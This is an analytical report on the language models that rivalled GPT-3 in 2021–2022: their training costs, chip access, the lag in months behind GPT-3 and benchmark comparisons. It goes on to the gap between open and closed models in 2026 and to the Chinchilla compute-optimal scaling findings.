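The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute, assuming 15% to 35% utilization for ordinary training. These estimates are very uncertain. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's figure, and without it the share falls to about 12%.

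At these shares, total spending was roughly 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, which would put the budget for the $2.7 million example at $12 million to $28 million. This is probably too high for a follower in 2021. The totals cover everything a company's researchers did in a year, including work on models it never released, and the companies of 2024 and 2025 also used computing power for tasks like generating synthetic training data. According to the hours EleutherAI published, the final run took about two thirds of the computing used for GPT-NeoX-20B. Biderman told Cottier that this was exceptional, because the group had already trained several smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky.

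Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work and skip many experiments, so final runs should take up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings. Cottier estimates that publishing such settings saves a follower about 8% of the total compute cost (interval 1% to 20%), so most of a follower's preliminary spending must have gone to things it couldn't look up, such as getting its own cluster to work.

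AI21 may be an example. If the 800 or so GPUs it used "over many months" were A100s rented for six months at the one-year discount, it would have paid about $6.5 million. At 30% utilization, Jurassic-1's final run would account for only $1.8 million of that.

### Who had the chips

The rivals got their computing power in very different ways:

| Model | Chips | Number | Source of access | Training compute (FLOP) |
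|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nvidia V100 | about 10,000 in the cluster | Provided by Microsoft | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | GPUs of an unnamed type | more than 800 | Rented | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| HyperCLOVA, 82 billion | Nvidia A100 | 1,024 | Owned | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| HyperCLOVA, 204 billion | unknown | unknown | Probably owned | unknown |
| PanGu-alpha, 207 billion | Huawei Ascend 910 | 2,048, later 1,024 | State-supported, with Huawei | 0.5 to 5.1 × 10²³ |
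| Wu Dao 2.0 | unknown | unknown | State-supported | unknown |
| Gopher | Google TPUv3 | several pods of up to 1,024 | Owned by the parent company | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia A100 | 2,240 to 3,360 in the reported set-ups | Owned by Nvidia | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Nvidia A100 | 96 | Donated | 5.7 × 10²² |

Narayanan and colleagues projected that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on a cluster the size of Naver's. At the same speed per GPU, all 4,480 A100s in Nvidia's Selene supercomputer would have taken about eight days.

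TPUs are harder to compare with GPUs, but Gopher's training time allows a rough conversion. Rae and colleagues trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020, at a Google data centre in Georgia. Dividing Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP by 920 hours gives about 150 petaFLOP/s of useful work, about as much as 1,450 A100s at Narayanan and colleagues' speed. DeepMind could have done more with the same chips if it had not lost time to recomputing activations, which Rae and colleagues call "an immense tax" on Gopher.

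Estimates for the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA differ by a factor of ten. A public database listed 5.4 × 10²² FLOP without a source, while Cottier preferred about 5 × 10²³. One of the two calculations behind his figure assumes that Naver trained the model on all 560 billion tokens of its corpus. But Naver trained the 82-billion-parameter version on only 300 billion tokens, and training the larger model on that many would have taken 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

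### Did computing power decide who matched GPT-3?

Rethink Priorities ranked computing power as a bigger obstacle than expertise, and the strongest evidence for that ranking is the list of developers who succeeded. Cottier surveyed language models up to September 2022 and found 13 that fitted his definition. He is 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known one came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with such a company. No university, volunteer group or government laboratory produced one alone. Even BLOOM, an open model from July 2022 that ran on a French state supercomputer, depended heavily on the AI company Hugging Face.

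Some of this is true by definition, because Cottier counts a model as GPT-3-like only if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, so every developer on his list must have had a lot of computing power. EleutherAI is better evidence because it had most of the other things it needed: training text, working code and people who had trained smaller models. It used 18% of GPT-3's compute, and its model was clearly weaker than GPT-3 on most language tests.

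Matching GPT-3 with the training methods of 2021 required access to roughly 10²³ FLOP, but that access was far from sufficient. Cottier guesses that thousands of companies and most states could have afforded the computing, yet only about ten organisations or partnerships built such a model in the first two years.

Google is the clearest case of an organisation that had the chips and didn't use them this way. Its 600-billion-parameter GShard model, published a month after the GPT-3 paper, needed about 45 times fewer processor-years than GPT-3, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). The processors were of different kinds, but a gap that large reflects a choice to use less computing power. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might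 not have been a priority.

By September 2021, Google had trained the 137-billion-parameter language model behind LaMDA, its dialogue system. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the model's training at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 75% more than GPT-3's. Cottier thinks it was probably weaker than GPT-3 overall, despite the extra computing power.

Cottier's explanation is that Google and DeepMind had the chips but were not convinced that scaling would be worthwhile. This fits Google better than DeepMind, which had begun to scale up its models before OpenAI published. EleutherAI was convinced from the start, since it was founded to build a model like GPT-3.

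Engineering skill is harder to separate from computing power because a team can partly replace one with the other. Cottier describes this with a simple model. At the Google Cloud price and 100% utilization, GPT-3's training compute would cost about $0.82 million. The actual budget is

$$0.82\ \text{million dollars} \times \frac{\text{total compute as a multiple of the final run} \times \text{share of list price paid}}{\text{utilization}}.$$

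A skilled team needs fewer trial runs and gets more out of each chip. It also tends to work for a company that owns its chips. Cottier's three examples show how far these advantages go:

| Team | Total compute / final run | Share of list price | Utilization | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory | 2 | 30% | 50% | $1.0 million |
| A startup with four experienced engineers | 4 | 35% | 40% | $2.9 million |
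| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 63% | 30% | $8.6 million |

Allowing for uncertainty, he rounds the first budget up to $2 million and the last to $10 million, with intervals of $0.5–5 million and $3–30 million. He is 70% confident that these conclusions are roughly right, and admits that utilization doesn't rise with experience as neatly as the model implies. Naver, for example, had its own cluster and a large engineering staff but reached only 20% utilization.

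The model doesn't account for teams that couldn't train a GPT-3-scale system however much they spent. Several of the experts Cottier interviewed stressed the importance of engineering, and one thought universities struggled to replicate GPT-3 mainly because they couldn't hire enough engineers. About 40% of the people on the teams he studied worked on infrastructure, such as splitting the model across chips.

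Cottier ranked skill below computing power partly because of the 16-to-1 cost ratio, which his later work with Epoch AI undermines. He also acknowledged that salaries are a poor measure of scarcity, since a company may have the money to hire four specialists and still not find them. The case for putting computing power first now depends mostly on the example of EleutherAI, but Cottier doubted that the team would have succeeded even with more GPUs. Both obstacles were real, but it is uncertain which was greater.

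AI21 was a small startup with no supercomputer, but it could rent GPUs and had raised more than three times Cottier's $10 million threshold. It had hired engineers who could keep a cluster large enough to train a GPT-3-scale model running, and its founders were willing to risk a substantial part of the company's money on one model. Many richer companies could have bought the same GPU-hours in 2021, but few had both the engineers and the willingness to spend millions on a language model.

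## How many months behind GPT-3 the rivals were

How far the rivals lagged behind GPT-3 depends on which two dates we compare and on what counts as catching up. DeepMind announced its model 18 months after OpenAI's paper, making it one of the last laboratories of 2021 to match GPT-3, but it had finished training the model seven months after the paper, before any other rival. AI21 announced Jurassic-1 after 14 months, but it let anyone sign up three months before OpenAI did.

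### Choosing the dates

OpenAI opened its API to invited developers two weeks after it published the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the paper by about four months, in which case the model had probably finished training by January 2020.

For a rival, the clock can stop when the developer finishes training, announces the model, publishes a technical paper or lets outsiders use it. This table counts the months from 28 May 2020, and a dash means there is no clear public date:

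| Model | Training finished | Announced | Technical paper | Usable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −4 or earlier | 0 | 0 | 0.5, by invitation |
| PanGu-alpha, 207 billion | probably after 11 | 11 | 11 | smaller versions only |
| HyperCLOVA, 204 billion | by 12, according to Naver | 12 | 15, for smaller versions | — |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | by 12, according to BAAI | 12 | none for the full model | — |
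| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 12–13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 13–14 | 16 | 16 | — |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 13–14 | 16 | 20 | selected testers only |
| Gopher | 7 | 18 | 18 | never |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 15–16 | 18 | 18 | — |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| OPT-175B | 19–20 | 23 | 23 | 23, on request |

The ranges in the second column are Ben Cottier's estimates, which give the month but not the day. For Jurassic-1, his 90% interval runs from April to August 2021. He also dated the end of PanGu-alpha's training to about October 2020, which would put it ahead of Gopher. The October date can't be right, because PanGu-alpha's training text included web pages from December 2020.

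Counting from the API launch shortens every gap by half a month, and counting from January 2020 lengthens it by four months. The January date is the fairest for comparing when models were finished. By that count, DeepMind had Gopher about 11 months after OpenAI had GPT-3.

The announcement dates also depend on how long each developer waited to announce its model. DeepMind waited about a year after training Gopher, Meta three or four months after training OPT-175B, and AI21 only a month or two. A ranking by announcement date therefore reflects publication policy as much as technical ability.

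### Choosing the test

GPT-3's rivals could match it in parameters, training compute, benchmark scores or the availability of weights. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so on the last of these a rival could only go further than OpenAI had. The first rival to pass each test, by date of announcement, was:

| Test | First rival to pass | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 billion parameters, sparse models included | Google's GShard | 1 |
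| At least 175 billion parameters, dense models only | PanGu-alpha | 11 |
| At least GPT-3's training compute, with published details | Jurassic-1 | 14 |
| About the same benchmark scores | Jurassic-1, in AI21's own tests | 14 |
| About the same scores, and weights that outsiders can get | OPT-175B (disputed) | 23 |

Gopher passed the tests for dense parameters, compute and scores seven months after GPT-3, if we go by when training finished. HyperCLOVA may have passed the compute test two months before Jurassic-1, but Naver never published how many tokens it trained the 204-billion-parameter version on.

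Wu Dao 2.0, with ten times GPT-3's parameters, almost certainly failed the compute test. Tsinghua KEG, the university research group that worked on it, wrote in 2022 that the model was a dense one with 4.8 billion parameters, expanded with 480 experts. If each token went to one expert, about 4.8 billion parameters were active. With two, it would have been about 8.5 billion, since 1.75 trillion divided by 480 is 3.6 billion. To reach GPT-3's training compute with so few active parameters, BAAI would have needed

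$$\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times (8.5 \times 10^9)} \approx 6 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

with two experts per token, or 11 trillion with one. Six trillion is ten times as many as Google used for GLaM.

One of the two standards Cottier used in his case studies is whether a model is "GPT-3-like", meaning that it is dense, predicts text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The model doesn't need to reach any particular score. Even HyperCLOVA's 82-billion-parameter version meets this standard.

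"Replication" is a stricter term. The developer must train a model with the same architecture from scratch, and its performance on the same benchmarks must be within 2% of the original's. Jurassic-1 matched GPT-3's average on AI21's ten tasks, but it isn't a replication because AI21 changed the layers and the vocabulary.

### Rivals that can't be compared with GPT-3

Several of the earliest rivals have no published scores on the tests OpenAI used for GPT-3. Naver tested HyperCLOVA in Korean, and Wu Dao 2.0 and the largest version of PanGu-alpha have no documented benchmark results. Inspur compared Yuan 1.0 mainly with other Chinese models, as Baidu did with ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

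The lags of 11 to 18 months measure how long these models took to reach GPT-3's size, and their ability can only be judged from indirect evidence. Cottier was 90% confident that PanGu-alpha was clearly less capable than GPT-3, because he estimated that it was trained with about a sixth as much compute. He gave HyperCLOVA only a 50% chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3.

The models tested in English are easier to compare, but their developers chose the tasks and wrote the prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), written mostly by researchers at Stanford University, found that models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's 16 main tasks.

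### HELM's independent comparison

In November 2022, the HELM team published results for 30 models from 12 organisations. The models included the original GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The team gave every model the same prompts, with five worked examples where the task allowed it. The 16 main tasks, all in English, included answering questions, summarizing news and detecting toxic comments. The team did not test Gopher, although they expected it to be "quite accurate".

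HELM ranks models by how often they beat each other. If a model is more accurate than 20 of the other 29 on one task, its win rate there is 20/29, or 69%. Its overall score is its average win rate across all tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which examines this method, reports that the ranking uses 65,000 test examples.

Win rates have two drawbacks as a measure of which models had caught up with GPT-3. They count a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of 20 points, so they can't show whether two models are within 2% of each other. They also depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a model's win rate can rise just because someone adds weaker ones.

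In the HELM evaluation, Megatron-Turing NLG came second in accuracy to text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. This independently confirms that Microsoft and Nvidia had passed the original GPT-3, at least on these tasks. The HELM team also counted OPT-175B among the most accurate models overall. The ten models that won more than 55% of their comparisons all had at least 50 billion parameters, which excludes GPT-NeoX-20B.

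The order changed from one kind of task to another:

- **Reasoning.** On artificial reasoning problems written in ordinary language, OPT-175B scored 29.4%. Of the models trained mainly on text, only text-davinci-002 did better, with 65.1%, so GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and BLOOM all scored no more than 29.4%.
- **School mathematics.** No model except OpenAI's two newest scored above 16% on GSM8K, a set of word problems.
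- **Facts.** Megatron-Turing NLG answered 38.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly without looking anything up. A model from the AI company Anthropic, with a tenth of the parameters, was about as accurate on most tasks but scored only 28.7% on this one.
- **Predicting text.** GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the best models at this, ahead of GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. EleutherAI and Meta had trained on text from the Pile, though, which was one of the three test collections.

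The HELM team found that a model's loss on the Pile was a poor predictor of its accuracy on tasks. A rival could therefore match GPT-3's loss without being as useful, or be as useful without matching its loss.

### OPT-175B, the first explicit replication

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The team wanted to roughly match GPT-3's sizes and performance so that more researchers could study how such models work and where they cause harm.

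The largest model has the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-3, and the same width. Meta trained it on different text, with smaller batches (2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million) and twice the peak learning rate. The text combined the training data of the earlier model RoBERTa, parts of the Pile, and the longest chain of comments from each thread in a large collection of Reddit discussions. Meta left out other parts of the Pile, mainly because they made training unstable in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The corpus had about 180 billion tokens and the training schedule ran to 300 billion, so the model would have read the text about 1.7 times on average.

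Training took about two months on 992 A100 GPUs. At the team's best reported speed, 147 teraFLOP/s per GPU, training on 300 billion tokens should have taken only 25 to 33 days, depending on whether that speed includes recomputed activations. Hardware failures account for some of the difference. They forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. The team also removed more than 100 servers from use.

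The loss also shot up several times. Each time, the team resumed training from an earlier saved version of the model with a lower learning rate. The team also briefly tried a simpler optimizer than Adam, but progress soon stalled. Meta published the team's logbook, which gave outsiders an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong in a run of this size.

Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil-society organisations had to apply for the full model. Rethink Priorities estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could get it this way.

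### Did OPT-175B match GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues at Meta tested OPT-175B on 16 of OpenAI's tasks, using OpenAI's prompts. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3's published scores on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both model families performed unpredictably as model size increased. They attributed this to small test sets, but AI21 had used 3,270 questions for one of those tasks, BoolQ.

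The OPT team left two tasks out of its averages, one that seemed to favour GPT-3 (MultiRC) and one that seemed to favour OPT (WiC). Cottier calculated that OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the remaining 14. For results with examples in the prompt, the paper's text describes the two models as similar, but a caption describes OPT as lagging behind GPT-3.

OPT-175B did better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. With no examples, its F1 score was 0.667 and GPT-3's was 0.628. With several examples and three possible answers, the scores were 0.812 and 0.672. But OPT-175B also chose the stereotyped version of a sentence slightly more often, 69.5% of the time compared with 67.2% for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Reddit discussions contributed to both results.

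Cottier classed OPT-175B as a successful replication because it "just" met his 2% threshold. He called the threshold somewhat arbitrary and had chosen it partly because Meta described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3, so Meta's description of its own model influenced the standard used to judge it.

Readers of his report objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse, and some thought it worse even than GPT-NeoX-20B. One reader suggested this might be because OpenAI had greatly improved its commercial GPT-3 since 2020, so users in 2022 were holding OPT to a higher standard. Cottier thought this didn't explain much, since Meta had compared OPT mainly with the scores from the 2020 paper. He conceded that if he were starting again, he would probably not call OPT-175B a successful replication. In January 2023, he added a note to his report saying that the model was "very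 likely" significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

Cottier's reply explains why the benchmark comparison was fair, but it doesn't show that the users' comparison was. Many of them probably had a newer OpenAI model in mind. HELM tested the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 separately, and text-davinci-002 was the most accurate of the 30 models. HELM's generally good results for OPT-175B are better evidence than impressions from people who may have used different versions of GPT-3.

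Still, the available tests are not precise enough for a 2% threshold. On HellaSwag, the HELM team measured 79.1% accuracy for OPT-175B when it scored each possible answer in a separate prompt with no examples. When it listed the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and gave five examples, accuracy fell to 30.2%, hardly better than guessing. A model can therefore match GPT-3 in one format and do poorly on the same questions in another.

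OPT-175B matched GPT-3's size and came close to its published scores, but it is still unclear whether it was equally capable in ordinary use. If OPT-175B is not counted as a replication, Cottier's survey, which ran to September 2022, includes no successful replication of GPT-3, and the replication lag is more than 27 months.

### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, followed in July 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. BigScience, an international group of researchers that Hugging Face brought together, built the model, and anyone could download it without applying. Cottier first rated BLOOM as similar to GPT-3, but his January 2023 note also applied to it.

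Tsinghua KEG announced GLM-130B on 4 August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. The group chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on a single server with eight 40 GB GPUs. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English, and reported 44.8% on the MMLU exams, 0.9 points above GPT-3.

The GLM-130B group also compared the three open models with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, the last-word test. GLM-130B scored 80.2%. Based on the leads the group reported, GPT-3 scored about 75%, OPT-175B about 74% and BLOOM about 67%. Some of these were early results. GLM-130B may also have had an advantage because the group devoted 5% of the model's training to examples of tasks with instructions, which OpenAI had not done with the original GPT-3.

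Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3. If so, it was the first model better than GPT-3 whose weights outsiders could get. The announcement described the weights as publicly available, but in October 2022 Cottier found that people had to fill in an application form to get them.

GLM-130B also shows that building a model may take up only a small part of a long lag. The project took about seven months, so 19 months of its 26-month lag had passed before it started. The group had the idea in December 2021 and first tried to train the model in January. Hardware failures, software bugs and a shortage of GPUs then delayed it for months, until the startup Zhipu AI provided computing power in late April. Training began on 6 May, and by 3 July the model had passed GPT-3 on MMLU.

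### Models that nobody announced

The public record can only show that a developer had caught up by a certain date, and some models may never have appeared in it.

Anthropic is the most plausible case of a rival matching GPT-3 internally. Former OpenAI employees, including some who had built GPT-3, founded the company in 2021. In a discussion of Cottier's report, one participant guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 in mid-2021, about six months after the company started. That would be about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper, around the same time as Jurassic-1.

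The guess is reasonable, but no published evidence supports the date. HELM shows only that by 2022 Anthropic had a private model with 52 billion parameters that ranked among the three most accurate. Anthropic is also an unusual follower, because its founders brought their experience from OpenAI and didn't have to work from its papers. Cottier considered it plausible that intelligence agencies had secret projects too, but he knew of none.

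### Open and closed models in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points, a measurement that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates to October 2025.

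For example, the open model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Any single comparison is very uncertain, since Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

Epoch's four-month estimate is for how far open models are behind a frontier that several companies keep advancing. It can't be compared directly with the 11 to 18 months that most of GPT-3's rivals took to appear, because those rivals were mostly closed and were catching up with one fixed model, often only in size.

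A fairer comparison uses the same definition for both periods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time from when a closed model first reached a score to the release of an open model with the same score. For OPT-175B, this lag is about 23 months, even if the model was somewhat worse than GPT-3, because no closed model from before GPT-3 came close to either. For GPT-J-6B, which EleutherAI released in June 2021, the lag is about 12 months. GPT-J-6B nearly matched the GPT-3 model of similar size.

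By this measure, open models were one to two years behind in 2021 and 2022 and about four months behind in 2026. Some of the change is real, since several well-funded companies now release the weights of their best models, while in 2021 the main group trying to do so was EleutherAI. But GPT-3 was also an unusually large advance that followers had to match all at once. Closed models now improve in smaller and more frequent steps, so there is nearly always a recent closed model at the same level as an open one.

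An open model can have a short lag and still score well below the best closed model. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, from the company Artificial Analysis, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 became the first closed model to reach that level. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a benchmark that uses photographs of IKEA furniture to test how well models understand its assembly.

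## Why these models were later judged too large for their data

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the company's own Gopher had about four times too many parameters for its compute budget, and that GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) were also too large. They had trained over 400 language models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann's team found instead that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, so if the parameters double, the tokens should too.

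### Over 400 training runs

The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team analysed the runs in three ways.

In one analysis, the team trained each size of model four times, with run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it identified the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size. The best model size and number of training tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

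Another analysis used nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, using more text for the smaller ones. As model size increased, the final loss fell and then rose. The team fitted a parabola to each budget's results and took its lowest point as the best model size, which grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

The team also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

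$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The N term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from having too little text. With fixed compute, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less text, which lowers the N term by α% and raises the D term by β%. The best split is where the two changes cancel out. If the exponents are equal, this happens at

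$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

which is the same ratio for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. DeepMind's fit gave slightly unequal exponents, with the best size growing as C^0.46.

The three analyses put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. According to the analysis of training curves, a model with 175 billion parameters makes sense only with 3.7 trillion tokens of text and 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, about 12 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A model about the size of MT-NLG would need 11 trillion tokens and 40 times the compute that Microsoft and Nvidia used.

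### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but they are half as wide, so it has a quarter of the parameters. Its training text came from MassiveText, the same collection used for Gopher.

| Test | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 exam subjects (five examples) | 43.9% | | 60.0% | 67.6% |
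| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | | | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-high, high-school reading (few-shot) | | | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (64 examples) | 71.2% | | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (zero-shot) | 60.5% | 78.2% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (zero-shot) | 76.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Winogrande, what a pronoun refers to (zero-shot) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
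| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (zero-shot) | 78.9% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning (zero-shot) | 81.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also beat MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on every test in the table except PIQA. Its average across LAMBADA, Winogrande, HellaSwag and PIQA was 78.7%, 0.7 points higher than MT-NLG's.

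These results also explain Gopher's puzzling 57% on TriviaQA, which came from a filtered version of the test. On the version OpenAI had used, Gopher scored 61.3%, still ten points below GPT-3. Chinchilla scored slightly above GPT-3.

Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came only partly from its better split of compute between model size and training text. DeepMind also switched to AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, and kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which it regretted not doing for Gopher. Both changes clearly helped when Hoffmann's team tested them on a model with 680 million parameters. Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher by the 6ND rule, although DeepMind treats their compute as equal. Chinchilla was also more likely to have trained on some of the test material, because it had four times as much training text. The team therefore put less weight on text prediction,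 where Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's law recommends a model with 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's analysis recommends one with 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) provides independent support, since about 20 tokens per parameter was also nearly optimal for its models, which were trained on the Pile.

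### Tokens per parameter

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. For GPT-3's compute, the best size is therefore

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 51 \text{ billion parameters},$$

trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The same calculation for the other dense models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best split of the same compute |
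|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion, 1.3 trillion |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion, 1.0 trillion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion, 1.0 trillion |
| HyperCLOVA, as tested | 82 billion | 150 billion | 1.8 | 25 billion, 0.5 trillion |
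| HyperCLOVA, in Naver's Studio | 82 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 | 35 billion, 0.7 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | the same |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 22 billion, 0.4 trillion |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 402 billion | 66 | 11 billion, 0.2 trillion |

PanGu-alpha was trained on between 0.2 and 2.0 tokens per parameter, depending on which of the disputed token counts is right. Jurassic-1's figure would be about 2.3 if its training data were counted in GPT-3's shorter tokens.

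EleutherAI divided its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B almost perfectly between model size and training data before anyone had published the rule for doing so, but this couldn't make up for having less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

Only the largest GPT-3 model was undertrained. OpenAI trained each of the eight sizes on 300 billion tokens, which works out to 23 tokens per parameter for the 13-billion-parameter model and 111 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

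### Did the rivals follow the 2020 advice or copy GPT-3?

Kaplan's exponents, 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens, can be applied in two ways. A developer could start from GPT-3 and scale it up or down according to the available compute. Or it could calculate the best size directly, as Hoffmann's team did to get 4.68 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP. For larger budgets, the two methods give very different answers:

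| Model | Actual parameters and tokens | Scaled from GPT-3 | Calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, in Naver's Studio | 82 billion, 300 billion | 101 billion, 244 billion | 179 billion, 137 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | the same | 312 billion, 168 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 247 billion, 341 billion | 440 billion, 191 billion |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 364 billion, 393 billion | 650 billion, 220 billion |

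Scaling up from GPT-3 according to the 2020 advice would have given Gopher slightly fewer parameters and MT-NLG far fewer. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute for MT-NLG but trained it on less text than OpenAI had used. Calculated directly, without GPT-3 as a starting point, the advice calls for even larger models and less text in every case. MT-NLG was therefore too large by the 2020 standard only if GPT-3 was the right starting point.

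Most developers seem to have copied their token counts from GPT-3. AI21, Naver and DeepMind all chose 300 billion tokens, as did Meta for OPT-175B, although their compute budgets differed by more than a factor of three. Under Kaplan's law, each budget would have had a different token count. DeepMind used 300 billion tokens even for a model with 44 million parameters.

Copying GPT-3's token count came close to following the law. The law scaled training text with compute to the power of only 0.27, so nearly tripling the compute required just 31% more text. A developer who believed the law therefore had little reason to think much about the number of tokens.

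### Why the two laws differed

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, designed for about 131 billion tokens, and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still near its peak at those points, so the losses were higher than in runs planned for those lengths. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly explains that Kaplan's team extrapolated from early training.

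Experiments from 2024 contradict this. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one part of the method at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

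| Change | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and other optimizer settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team had itself first found an exponent of 0.88, before correcting for batch size to get 0.73.

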